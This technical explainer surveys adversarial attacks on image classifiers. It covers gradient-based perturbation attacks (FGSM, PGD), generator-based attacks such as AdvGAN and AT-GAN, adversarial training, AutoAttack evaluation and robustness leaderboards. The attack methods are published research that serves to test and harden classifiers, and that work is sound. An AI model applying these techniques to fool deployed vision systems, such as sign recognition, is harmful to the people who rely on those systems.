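# How well generated adversarial examples fool adversarially trained classifiers, with and without access to the model

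## Adversarial examples, generators and what an attacker may know

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or a thousand kinds of object. An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately found or made, and that the classifier labels wrongly but a person labels correctly. Most research starts from an existing image and changes it slightly. Another line of work, which emerged around 2018, uses generative models (networks that turn random numbers into pictures) to make whole images that people recognise easily but the classifier gets wrong. Developers can harden a classifier by adversarial training, which means training it on adversarial examples computed against it as it learns. This helps a good deal against slight changes. Whether it helps against generated images is a separate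 question, and the published success rates depend heavily on what the attacker knew about the classifier and how the experimenters counted successes.

### Small changes to an existing image

An image is represented as a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The classifier assigns a confidence to every label, and $f(x)$ is the label with the highest confidence. These confidences depend on the classifier's parameters $\theta$, which are millions of numbers set during training. A loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the confidences fit the correct label $y$. It is close to zero when $y$ gets nearly all the confidence and large when $y$ gets almost none. Training adjusts $\theta$ to reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same calculus to change the image instead, holding $\theta$ fixed and computing the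 gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

The attack changes every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$, up or down, whichever increases the classifier's error more. In one example, GoogLeNet, a classifier for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, the altered photograph looked the same to a person, but the network labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

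Their explanation is that many tiny effects add up. If the classifier's score were a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $a$, the attack would shift the score by $\epsilon a n$. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon$.

The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, and it means little until one knows the norm that measures it. Two norms matter here:

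$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \qquad\qquad \|x'-x\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i (x'_i - x_i)^2}$$

The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel, while the $\ell_2$ norm measures straight-line distance. For example, images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, have 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, all 784 pixels can change by 0.3, which can give an $\ell_2$ distance of 8.4. An $\ell_2$ budget of 1 allows far less total change, but it allows one pixel to go from black to white, which the $\ell_\infty$ budget does not.

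Budgets also differ by dataset. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) allowed 0.3 on MNIST but only 8 steps out of 255, about 0.03, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The MNIST budget is much larger than the panda's 0.007. Goodfellow and colleagues justified a similar budget, 0.25, by arguing that an MNIST pixel is essentially either ink or no ink, so people can still read the altered digits easily.

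An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label $t$. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes the targeted version as a search for the $x'$ that minimises the loss for label $t$, subject to $\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$ and to every pixel staying between 0 and 1. Targeted attacks are harder because only $t$ counts as a success, so their success rates are not directly comparable with those of untargeted attacks.

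### Generators

An attacker does not have to start from an existing photograph. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. An attacker could put graffiti on an existing sign, or make a new one with a different font and a smaller size, chosen so that drivers recognise it but the classifier does not. The new sign need not be close, in any norm, to an existing sign. To search for such images systematically, the attacker needs a way to produce plausible new images of a chosen class, which two families of generative model provide.

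The older is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks inside the method and has nothing to do with attacks on classifiers.) The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, and outputs an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Training alternates between them: $D$ improves at telling real images from generated ones, and $G$ changes so that $D$ gets its images wrong. In symbols,

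$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

where the first average runs over real images and the second over random codes. A plain GAN gives no control over what the picture shows. A class-conditional GAN also feeds the generator a label $y$, the intended label, so that $G(z, y)$ with $y = 7$ should look like a seven. The variant that matters most below, AC-GAN, adds an auxiliary classifier to the training, and the generator's loss falls when that classifier assigns its images to the intended label. The auxiliary classifier is the attacker's own and is distinct from the classifier under attack.

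A diffusion model builds its image in many steps where a GAN takes one. In training, one mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $n$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\; n$$

with $\bar\alpha_t$ falling from nearly 1 (almost no noise) to nearly 0 (almost nothing else) as $t$ rises. The network learns to estimate $n$ from $x_t$. Generation runs backwards. It starts from pure noise, removes part of the noise that the network estimates, and repeats this for tens or hundreds of steps until a clean image remains. A label or a written description, given as a further input, determines what the image shows. Many diffusion models do all this on a compressed version of the image, which a separate decoder expands into pixels at the end. For an attacker the steps are what matters, because each of them is an opportunity to nudge the unfinished picture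 toward something the classifier will get wrong. A finished GAN offers fewer handles: the code $z$, or the generator's own weights.

### Definitions, and a clash over "unrestricted"

With images made from nothing, "the classifier is wrong" needs a standard to be wrong against. Song and colleagues use an oracle $o$, a function that returns the label a person would give. Its domain $\mathcal{O}$ contains only images that look realistic to people, so a patch of static that the classifier confidently labels "gibbon" does not qualify. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of existing images, normally the test set. They define the perturbation-based adversarial examples as

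$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; \exists\, x' \in \mathcal{T},\ \|x - x'\| \le \epsilon,\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

In words: somewhere within the budget there is an existing image that the classifier gets right, the true label has not changed on the way from there to $x$, and the classifier now gets it wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples need much less:

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \;:\; o(x) \ne f(x)\}$$

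The first set is a subset of the second. In practice, they differ in how researchers determine $o(x)$. For a perturbation within a small budget, researchers take the true label from the original image. A generated image has no original, only an intended label. Whether people agree with that label is an empirical question, and it has caused some problems in this literature.

Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AT-GAN*, use the same word for something narrower. AT-GAN is an attack in which one first trains an ordinary class-conditional GAN and then retrains its generator against a particular classifier, so that in the ideal case every random code yields a misclassified image. To set this apart from the earlier work, they define an unrestricted adversarial example as an image $G(z^*)$ whose code $z^*$ lies within $\epsilon$ of another code $z$, where the classifier gets $G(z)$ right and $G(z^*)$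 wrong and both images have the same true label. For their own product they introduce a new term, the non-constrained adversarial examples,

$$\mathcal{A}_n = \{G^*(z) \;:\; o(G^*(z)) \ne f(G^*(z))\}$$

with $G^*$ the retrained generator, and they state that $\mathcal{A}_p \subset \mathcal{A}_u \subset \mathcal{A}_n$, each set containing the one before.

This ordering is questionable. Song and colleagues use the neighbourhood of a code as a penalty in their search procedure, to stop the search from repeatedly returning the same picture for each class, but it is not part of their definition. The ordering does not follow from the narrowed definitions either. The set $\mathcal{A}_n$ holds only what one particular generator $G^*$ can output, and a slightly altered test photograph, or an image found by searching the codes of a different generator, need not be among those outputs.

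Under the broad definition, any output of $G^*$ that people recognise and the classifier mislabels satisfies $o(x) \ne f(x)$, so the non-constrained examples are a subset of the unrestricted ones, defined by how they are made. From here on, "unrestricted" has the broad sense, and "non-constrained" refers only to images that a specially trained generator outputs directly from random noise.

### What the attacker holds

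In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and parameters and can compute gradients through it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines the term more broadly to include knowledge of the training data. It acknowledges that this is a very strong assumption but justifies it as a test against the worst case. Access to the gradients is the essential part for the attacks discussed here.

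Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "semi-white-box" for attacks that use a trained generator. Training the generator in their system, AdvGAN, requires access to the target classifier because the generator's loss includes the target's output. This takes no less access than a white-box attack, but once training is finished, the attacker can produce adversarial examples with the generator alone. AT-GAN is also semi-white-box by this criterion. Wang and colleagues list its main results under "white-box", but they note that the trained generator works without the target classifier or its gradients.

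A black-box attacker has no access to the target's parameters and can attack in two ways. The first is a transfer attack, in which the attacker trains or downloads another classifier, called the surrogate model, attacks it with white-box methods and submits the resulting images to the target. This works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, and how often they do is called transferability. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker does not need to interact with the target before submitting the images.

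A transfer attack usually still needs data, so the label "black-box" can understate what the attacker has access to. Song and colleagues tested transfer between classifiers trained on the same dataset. They trained their generator on all of that dataset, including the test images, because they assumed that attackers can get plenty of images. NIST uses "gray-box" for the range between white-box and black-box, and counts access to data distributed like the training data as a gray-box assumption.

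The other way is to query the target, submitting images as any paying customer of a cloud service could and working from the replies. In a score-based attack, the replies include the confidences, so the attacker can make small changes to the input and estimate the gradient from how the confidences change. In a decision-based attack, the target returns only the final label. The Boundary Attack, an early example, takes random steps along the border between two labels. The main drawback of both kinds of attack is the number of queries they need, which NIST puts at typically below 1,000 for recent methods.

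Some attacks combine queries to the target with gradients from a surrogate model. In the black-box version of AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues query the target to train a surrogate that imitates its outputs. They train the generator with the surrogate's gradients rather than the target's, query the target again with the new adversarial images, and repeat.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attack images that the target misclassifies. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. On the same set of images, the two add up to 100%. For example, when Song and colleagues tested their images on a different digit classifier, it labelled 77.1% of them correctly, which they report as a success rate of 22.9%.

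Subtracting robust accuracy from 100% gives the attack success rate only if both are measured on the same set of images. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 test images right, and an attack then makes it misclassify 45 of those 90. Its robust accuracy is 45%. Many papers would report an attack success rate of 50%, because they count only the images that the classifier got right before the attack. A paper that counts all 100 would report 55%.

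Xiao and colleagues write that AdvGAN took first place in a public black-box contest on MNIST "with 92.76% accuracy". This figure is the adversarially trained classifier's accuracy under attack, though it could be mistaken for the attack's success rate. AdvGAN fooled the classifier on 7.24% of the images.

There is no common test set for generated images. A classifier's error rate on images from a GAN cannot be calculated from its robust accuracy on perturbed test images, and it is measured over whichever images the experimenters chose to generate and keep. In one experiment by Song and colleagues, the pool was designed to contain only images the classifier had misclassified, and the reported success rate is the share of those images that human annotators assigned to the intended label.

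## How adversarial training resists white-box attacks

In adversarial training, the defender runs the white-box attack first and trains the network on the altered images with their original, correct labels.

### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a single optimisation problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

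The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible for a given image $x$ and fixed parameters $\theta$. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that the loss is computed on the worst version of each image instead of the image itself. If the inner maximum is close to zero for an image, no allowed change to that image can fool the classifier.

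The difficulty is that nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network of useful size. Seen as a function of $\delta$, the loss has a great many peaks, so in practice an attack supplies an approximation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in a single step of size $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and computes a new gradient at each:

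$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the budget. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm this only means clipping: any pixel that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value goes back to exactly $\epsilon$ away, and any value below 0 or above 1 goes back into range. (The method "descends" on the negative of the loss, so it climbs the loss.)

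On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and seven steps of size 2. For a pixel with the value 100, the attack starts at a random value between 92 and 108, say 103. If the loss gradient at that pixel is positive, the next steps move it to 105, 107, and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. The pixel stays there unless the gradient changes sign, which can happen because the other pixels are also changing. After the seventh step, the training program computes the loss on the finished image and uses its gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ to update them. It then attacks the updated network with the next batch of images.

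This last update treats $\delta$ as fixed, although the worst $\delta$ depends on $\theta$. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, under certain conditions, the gradient of the maximum loss with respect to $\theta$ equals the gradient of the loss with $\delta$ fixed at its worst value. Those conditions do not strictly hold for neural networks, whose loss has kinks, and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged both problems but relied on the observation that the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

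To test whether PGD comes close enough to the true maximum, they also started it from 100,000 random points within the budget around each of a handful of test images. The runs ended at many different peaks of almost the same height, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies on gradients alone. This is unproven, since a much higher peak could exist where gradient steps rarely lead.

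### What robust training discards

A linear classifier shows what the objective does to a model, because there the inner maximum has an exact formula. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and the classifier outputs the sign of a weighted sum $w \cdot x$. The margin $y\,(w \cdot x)$ is positive when the classifier is right. An attacker who may change every feature by $\epsilon$ does the most damage by moving each one against its weight, which costs $\epsilon |w_i|$ per feature:

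$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} y\, w\cdot(x+\delta) \;=\; y\, w\cdot x \;-\; \epsilon \|w\|_1, \qquad \|w\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|$$

If an attack can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the worst-case change lowers every margin of a linear classifier with weights $w$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. This reduction is the sum of many tiny effects, which is also how Goodfellow and colleagues explained why a slightly altered image of a panda was misclassified.

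Suppose a classifier has one strong feature and 900 weak ones. The strong feature equals the label $y$ in 95% of images and $-y$ in the rest. Each weak feature equals $0.1\,y$ plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label only 54% of the time. Averaging all 900 reduces the noise's standard deviation to 1/30, while the signal stays at 0.1. The average has the wrong sign only when the noise opposes the signal by more than three standard deviations, so a classifier that uses it is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will therefore make the classifier rely heavily on the weak features.

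An attack with a budget of 0.2 makes the averaging classifier much less accurate than one that uses only the strong feature. The averaging classifier has 900 weights of 1/900, so $\|w\|_1 = 1$ and the attack lowers its typical margin by 0.2, from 0.1 to −0.1. Its accuracy drops from 99.9% to 0.1%. The classifier that uses only the strong feature, with weight 1, also loses 0.2, but its margin falls only from 1 to 0.8, and its accuracy stays at 95%.

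Training with the min-max objective produces this solution automatically. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds 0.1 to the average margin but lets the attacker subtract 0.2, so it lowers the margin under attack, and it also adds noise. A unit of weight on the strong feature adds 0.9 and lets the attacker subtract the same 0.2. Robust training therefore sets the weak weights to zero, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by almost five points. At a budget of 0.05, the weak features would add more to the margin than the attacker could subtract, and training would keep them. The features that the classifier learns to ignore therefore depend on the budget the defender chose.

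Adversarial training has the same kind of drawback in deep networks, although they are not linear. It also requires more capacity than ordinary training. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, the networks assigned every image the same label, even though the same networks learned to classify images under ordinary training.

### Single-step, ensemble and PGD training

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimated that training with a ten-step PGD attack takes about nine times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training. Training on FGSM images instead needs only one extra gradient per image. For a linear classifier, FGSM training would be just as effective, because a single step finds the exact worst case. For a deep network, it works at small perturbation budgets,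 where the loss is close to linear around each image, but can fail completely at larger ones.

FGSM jumps the full distance $\epsilon$ at once, so training on its examples lowers the loss where the jump lands, but not necessarily at the points in between. Suppose, as an invented example, that the loss along the jump is $100\,s\,(0.3 - s)$, where $s$ is the distance travelled and the budget is 0.3. At the original image the loss is 0 and the slope is upward, so FGSM jumps to $s = 0.3$, where the loss is again 0 and the classifier looks perfectly robust. PGD with steps of 0.05 follows the same slope and reaches $s = 0.15$ after three steps. The loss there is 2.25, which means, with the usual logarithmic loss, that the classifier gives the correct label a probability of only about 10%.

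Researchers call this gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but the gradient at the original image no longer leads to them. Label leaking is a second shortcut. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change, so the network can learn to infer the label from the change itself. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM images at large budgets had no robustness against PGD.

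Later work named the sudden version of this collapse catastrophic overfitting and measured it more precisely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) includes results for CIFAR-10 classifiers trained with plain FGSM. At a budget of 2/255, the classifier labelled 90.81% of unaltered test images correctly and 74.72% under a strong combination of attacks. At 12/255, it still labelled 80.23% of unaltered images correctly but 0.00% under attack, so clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse.

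Starting from a randomly altered image helps single-step training, but the method can still fail at large perturbation budgets. N-FGSM, which adds noise before its single step, kept 30.17% accuracy at 12/255 in the same experiments. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared N-FGSM with ten-step PGD training at four budgets on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels. The two were within about a point of each other at the three smaller budgets (22.68% for N-FGSM and 23.78% for PGD training at the smallest). At the largest budget, PGD training kept 4.13% and N-FGSM fell to 0%.

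Single-step adversarial training can still be unstable. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a single-step method that collapsed in about half of its runs without a safeguard. With the safeguard, four runs on CIFAR-10 averaged 50.45% robust accuracy at 8/255, slightly above the best published single-step methods, and none collapsed. A multi-step PGD method was more robust still but took several times as much computation.

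Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, adds images made against other, already trained networks. The network in training cannot weaken these attacks by distorting its own gradients, because the attacks do not use them. But the other networks stay fixed as it learns, so the images are not tailored to the weaknesses that remain. Ensemble training was meant for black-box attackers, and Mądry and colleagues reported that white-box PGD reliably fools networks trained this way. Of the three methods, only PGD training searches for the current network's weaknesses with an attack that a curved loss does not easily disrupt.

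### The first results, on MNIST and CIFAR-10

In the 2017 experiments that established PGD training as the standard method, Mądry and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST against 40 PGD steps of size 0.01, with a budget of 0.3. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 99.2% on unaltered digits and 6.4% under FGSM. With PGD training, it was 98.8% on unaltered digits and 95.6% under FGSM. PGD with 40 steps from one random start lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy to 93.2%, and 100 steps with 20 restarts lowered it to 89.3%. The classifier was the same under all three attacks, so the drop of about six points from 95.6% to 89.3% comes entirely from the effort put into the attack.

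CIFAR-10 was much harder. A wide residual network adversarially trained with pixel changes of up to 8/255 classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Under attacks of the same size, its accuracy fell to 56.1% with FGSM and 45.8% with 20 steps of PGD.

These accuracies are of historical interest, but the CIFAR-10 measurement has also held up unusually well. Much stronger attacks have since reduced the published model's accuracy only to 44.04%, according to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers. Many other defences of that period fared far worse. RobustBench lists several methods, published in 2019 and 2020 as improvements in robustness, whose models correctly classify about 90% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images but less than 1% under attack.

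### AutoAttack and the leaderboard

Those collapses came from weak tests, which are easy to produce when the defender chooses the attack, its step size and its number of steps. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, removes that choice by running four fixed attacks. The first is a version of PGD that shortens its steps when the loss stops rising. The second is a targeted version that pushes the image toward particular wrong labels, using a loss designed to keep gradients useful even when the classifier is extremely confident. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest point at which the label changes and checks whether it lies within the budget. The fourth, the Square Attack, alters random square patches and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. It uses no gradients, so masking them offers no protection against it. An image counts toward robust accuracy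 only if the classifier still labels it correctly after all four attacks.

AutoAttack can also overestimate a defence's robustness, particularly when gradients do not pass properly through one of its components. RobustBench therefore also records the "best known" robust accuracy, which accounts for attacks that researchers designed for a specific model. One entry from 2020 uses an activation function that switches off most of the network's units. Its robust accuracy is 18.50% under AutoAttack, but more restarts, mainly of the Square Attack, reduced it to 7.40%.

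The leading CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255, as of April 2026, were these:

| Model | Parameters | Synthetic training images | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | over 316 million | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | over 316 million | 300 million | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 79 million | 300 million | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
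| WideResNet-70-16, the record holder of early 2023 | 267 million | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |

A WideResNet is a convolutional network with unusually many channels per layer, and the two numbers in its name give its depth and width. MeanSparse is an operation added after training that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. It seemed to raise accuracy under attack by 1.5 percentage points. But a PGD attack that replaced the operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced accuracy to 73.10%, lower than that of the network without MeanSparse.

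On ImageNet, the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones, and its most robust ImageNet entry is a Swin-L (a large transformer network) with MeanSparse. The model's accuracy is 78.80% on unaltered photographs and 62.12% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack figures for two MeanSparse models on CIFAR-10 were about two and three points too high, so the ImageNet figure may be too high as well.

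All the leading CIFAR-10 models train on synthetic images that a diffusion model generates in the style of the dataset, because adversarial training badly overfits the 50,000 real training images. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) trained the same transformer on different mixtures of real and generated images. Its accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with real images alone and 73.77% with nine generated images for every real one. The generated images are ordinary samples that nobody selected to fool a classifier, and the PGD attack alters them during training.

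Adversarially trained models still lose accuracy on unaltered images, and the size of the loss depends on the comparison. Bunzel compares robust models with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.00% on ImageNet. On unaltered images, the top robust CIFAR-10 entry makes more than twelve times as many mistakes as the best ordinary classifier, and the top robust ImageNet entry is 12.2 points less accurate. Part of this gap comes from differences in architecture rather than robustness. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture, the average gap was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The gap is smaller for the leading CIFAR-10 models. RobustBench's own ordinary WideResNet reaches 94.78%, only about a point above the top robust entry, though the robust network is much larger and was trained on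 far more data.

### How far scale can take it

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether CIFAR-10 robustness was still unsolved simply because nobody had trained large enough models on enough data. They trained WideResNets of 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality, which they measured by FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where 0 means identical). To the results they fitted formulas which, for perfect synthetic data, take the form

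$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

where $L$ is the loss (a mixture of clean and adversarial loss), $N$ the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. $E$ does not, so it sets the limit that no amount of scale can pass. With poorer synthetic data the limit is worse.

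The formulas indicated that the record model of 2023 was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. The 79-million-parameter network in the table, trained with the same amount, beat it by almost a point, and more computation then produced the 73.71% model. The formulas also predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90%. Reaching that level would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times what the 73.71% model used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

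To explain the missing 10%, the research team examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best model. Three team members labelled the altered images and were right on about 64% of them. Assuming people would label all the other test images correctly, human accuracy is 90.46%. The team then judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the altered picture no longer clearly showed its original class, such as a horse. In 39% of the invalid images, the classifier and most of the people agreed on the same label, which was not the original class.

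This undermines an assumption behind nearly all these figures, that a change within the budget doesn't alter the true label. At 8/255 on 32 × 32 photographs, it sometimes does, at least when the attack targets a robust network, whose gradients tend to produce changes that are meaningful to people. More than a quarter of the best model's recorded failures may be errors in the benchmark. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49%.

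The close match between the predicted plateau and the human score is weaker evidence than it looks. The prediction extrapolates across almost nine orders of magnitude, and the human score comes from three people who worked on the project. The human score also depends on which network AutoAttack was attacking, so there is no strong reason for the two numbers to match. The invalid images are stronger evidence, because anyone can inspect them.

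Progress since then has been modest on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues reported 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on unaltered images for a large vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. They trained it for the equivalent of 10,000 passes through the dataset. They compared their result with 71.07%, the top score in the copy of the leaderboard they used. RobustBench did not list their model as of April 2026, so the result has not had the scrutiny that lowered MeanSparse's score. Still, it is about a percentage point above that of Bartoldson and colleagues' model, and nothing in the architecture should hide gradients.

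The larger gain came on ImageNet. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang and colleagues, 2024, a different group from the one behind AT-GAN) describes adversarial training of a giant vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a web-scale image collection. It reports an 11.4-point improvement over the previous $\ell_\infty$ record under AutoAttack. That record was just under 60%, which would put the new model at about 71%, well above the leading entry in Bunzel's comparison. CIFAR-10 has no comparable supply of real photographs, so the plateau that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted does not apply to ImageNet.

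### Attacks tried and bounds proved

The 73.71% figure holds only for the attacks tried so far, limited to 8/255 per pixel, and a better attack can only lower it. It is also a poor guide to robustness at other budgets. When Mądry and colleagues raised the attack budget on MNIST beyond the 0.3 used in training, accuracy soon fell sharply. They also pointed out that the test becomes meaningless above 0.5, because the attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. Resistance in one norm doesn't ensure resistance in another either. *Auto-ART* (2026), a testing framework, attacked ten RobustBench models in the $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_1$ norms and reported worst-case failures that the usual $\ell_\infty$ test had missed.

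A certified defence proves that no attack within the budget can succeed, rather than searching for one that does. For the linear classifier above, no allowed change can alter the label if the margin exceeds $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. For a deep network, one common method starts with the range of values each pixel may take, from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$, and computes the lowest and highest value each unit in the next layer could then have. It repeats this layer by layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is still above the highest possible score of every other label, the image is certified.

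These ranges are too wide because they allow every unit to take its worst value at the same time, which no single image could cause. The excess grows with each layer. Defenders therefore train the network to keep the ranges narrow, which greatly reduces its accuracy. One such model on RobustBench, a five-layer network from 2020 tested at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The proof covers 32.24% of the test images, and the model still labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures. Only the upper bound is known for the 73.71% model.

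The proof covers a small box around each existing test image, the same region that adversarial training is meant to protect. An image generated from random noise will usually lie outside all of these boxes, where neither the proof nor the measured robust accuracy applies.

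## Generators that add a small perturbation to an existing image

A generator can output a perturbation instead of a whole image. The attacker adds the perturbation to an existing image and keeps it within the usual budget. This attack differs from PGD only in how it finds the perturbation, so comparing the two isolates the effect of using a generator. If bounded generators fooled adversarially trained classifiers far more often than PGD does, using a generator would be enough by itself to defeat adversarial training. The limited direct evidence suggests instead that a generator finds roughly what a thorough PGD search finds within the same budget, but faster.

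### How AdvGAN works

AdvGAN, the attack by Xiao and colleagues, trains a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ while the target classifier $f$ stays fixed. The generator takes an existing image $x$ instead of a random code and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ with the same dimensions as the image. The altered image is the sum $x + G(x)$. The generator's loss has three terms.

The first is the GAN objective, with altered images in the place of wholly generated ones:

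$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))]$$

The discriminator tries to tell altered images from real ones, which pushes the generator toward perturbations that look natural. The second term rewards misclassification. For a targeted attack with the wrong label $t$, it is the target classifier's loss for that label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\ell_f(x + G(x),\, t)]$$

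In the experiments, $\ell_f$ was the highest score among the other labels minus the score of the target label $t$, with a minimum of zero. Suppose the image shows an 8, the target label is "3", and the classifier gives "8" the highest score, 5, and "3" a score of 2. The loss is then $5 - 2 = 3$. It falls to zero once "3" has the highest score, and this term then stops changing the generator.

The third term limits the size of the perturbation:

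$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\max(0,\, \|G(x)\|_2 - c)]$$

Perturbations shorter than $c$ cost nothing, and longer ones cost more the further they exceed it. The full objective, with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that the attacker chooses, is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{hinge}}$$

AdvGAN trains its generator using the same kind of image gradient that PGD computes, passed back through $f$. PGD uses this gradient to perturb one image, while AdvGAN uses it to update the generator's weights, which changes the perturbations for all images. After training, perturbing a new image takes one pass through $G$ and no gradients.

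The hinge term discourages perturbations with a large $\ell_2$ norm but does not strictly limit their size. The experiments capped the $\ell_\infty$ norm of every attack's perturbation, so a separate step, such as clipping, has to enforce that cap.

Against undefended networks, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of MNIST images with its full objective, 91.1% without the discriminator, and 86.2% when a plain $\ell_2$ penalty also replaced the hinge. The discriminator is meant to make the images realistic, and it is unclear why it also raises the success rate by seven points, though it may make training steadier. On 100 ImageNet-style photographs, with no pixel changing by more than 0.01, AdvGAN made an undefended Inception-v3 classifier output a randomly chosen wrong label every time. Crowd workers who saw each altered photograph next to its original picked the altered one as more realistic in 49.4%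 of cases, about the same as guessing.

### Results on adversarially trained networks

Xiao and colleagues also tested three small MNIST networks and two residual networks for CIFAR-10, each with three kinds of adversarial training: on FGSM images, with an ensemble, and on PGD images. AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. The PGD-trained networks gave these results:

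| PGD-trained network | Dataset | FGSM | Per-image optimisation | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MNIST | 4.4% | 2.96% | 5.6% |
| B | MNIST | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| C | MNIST | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.47% |
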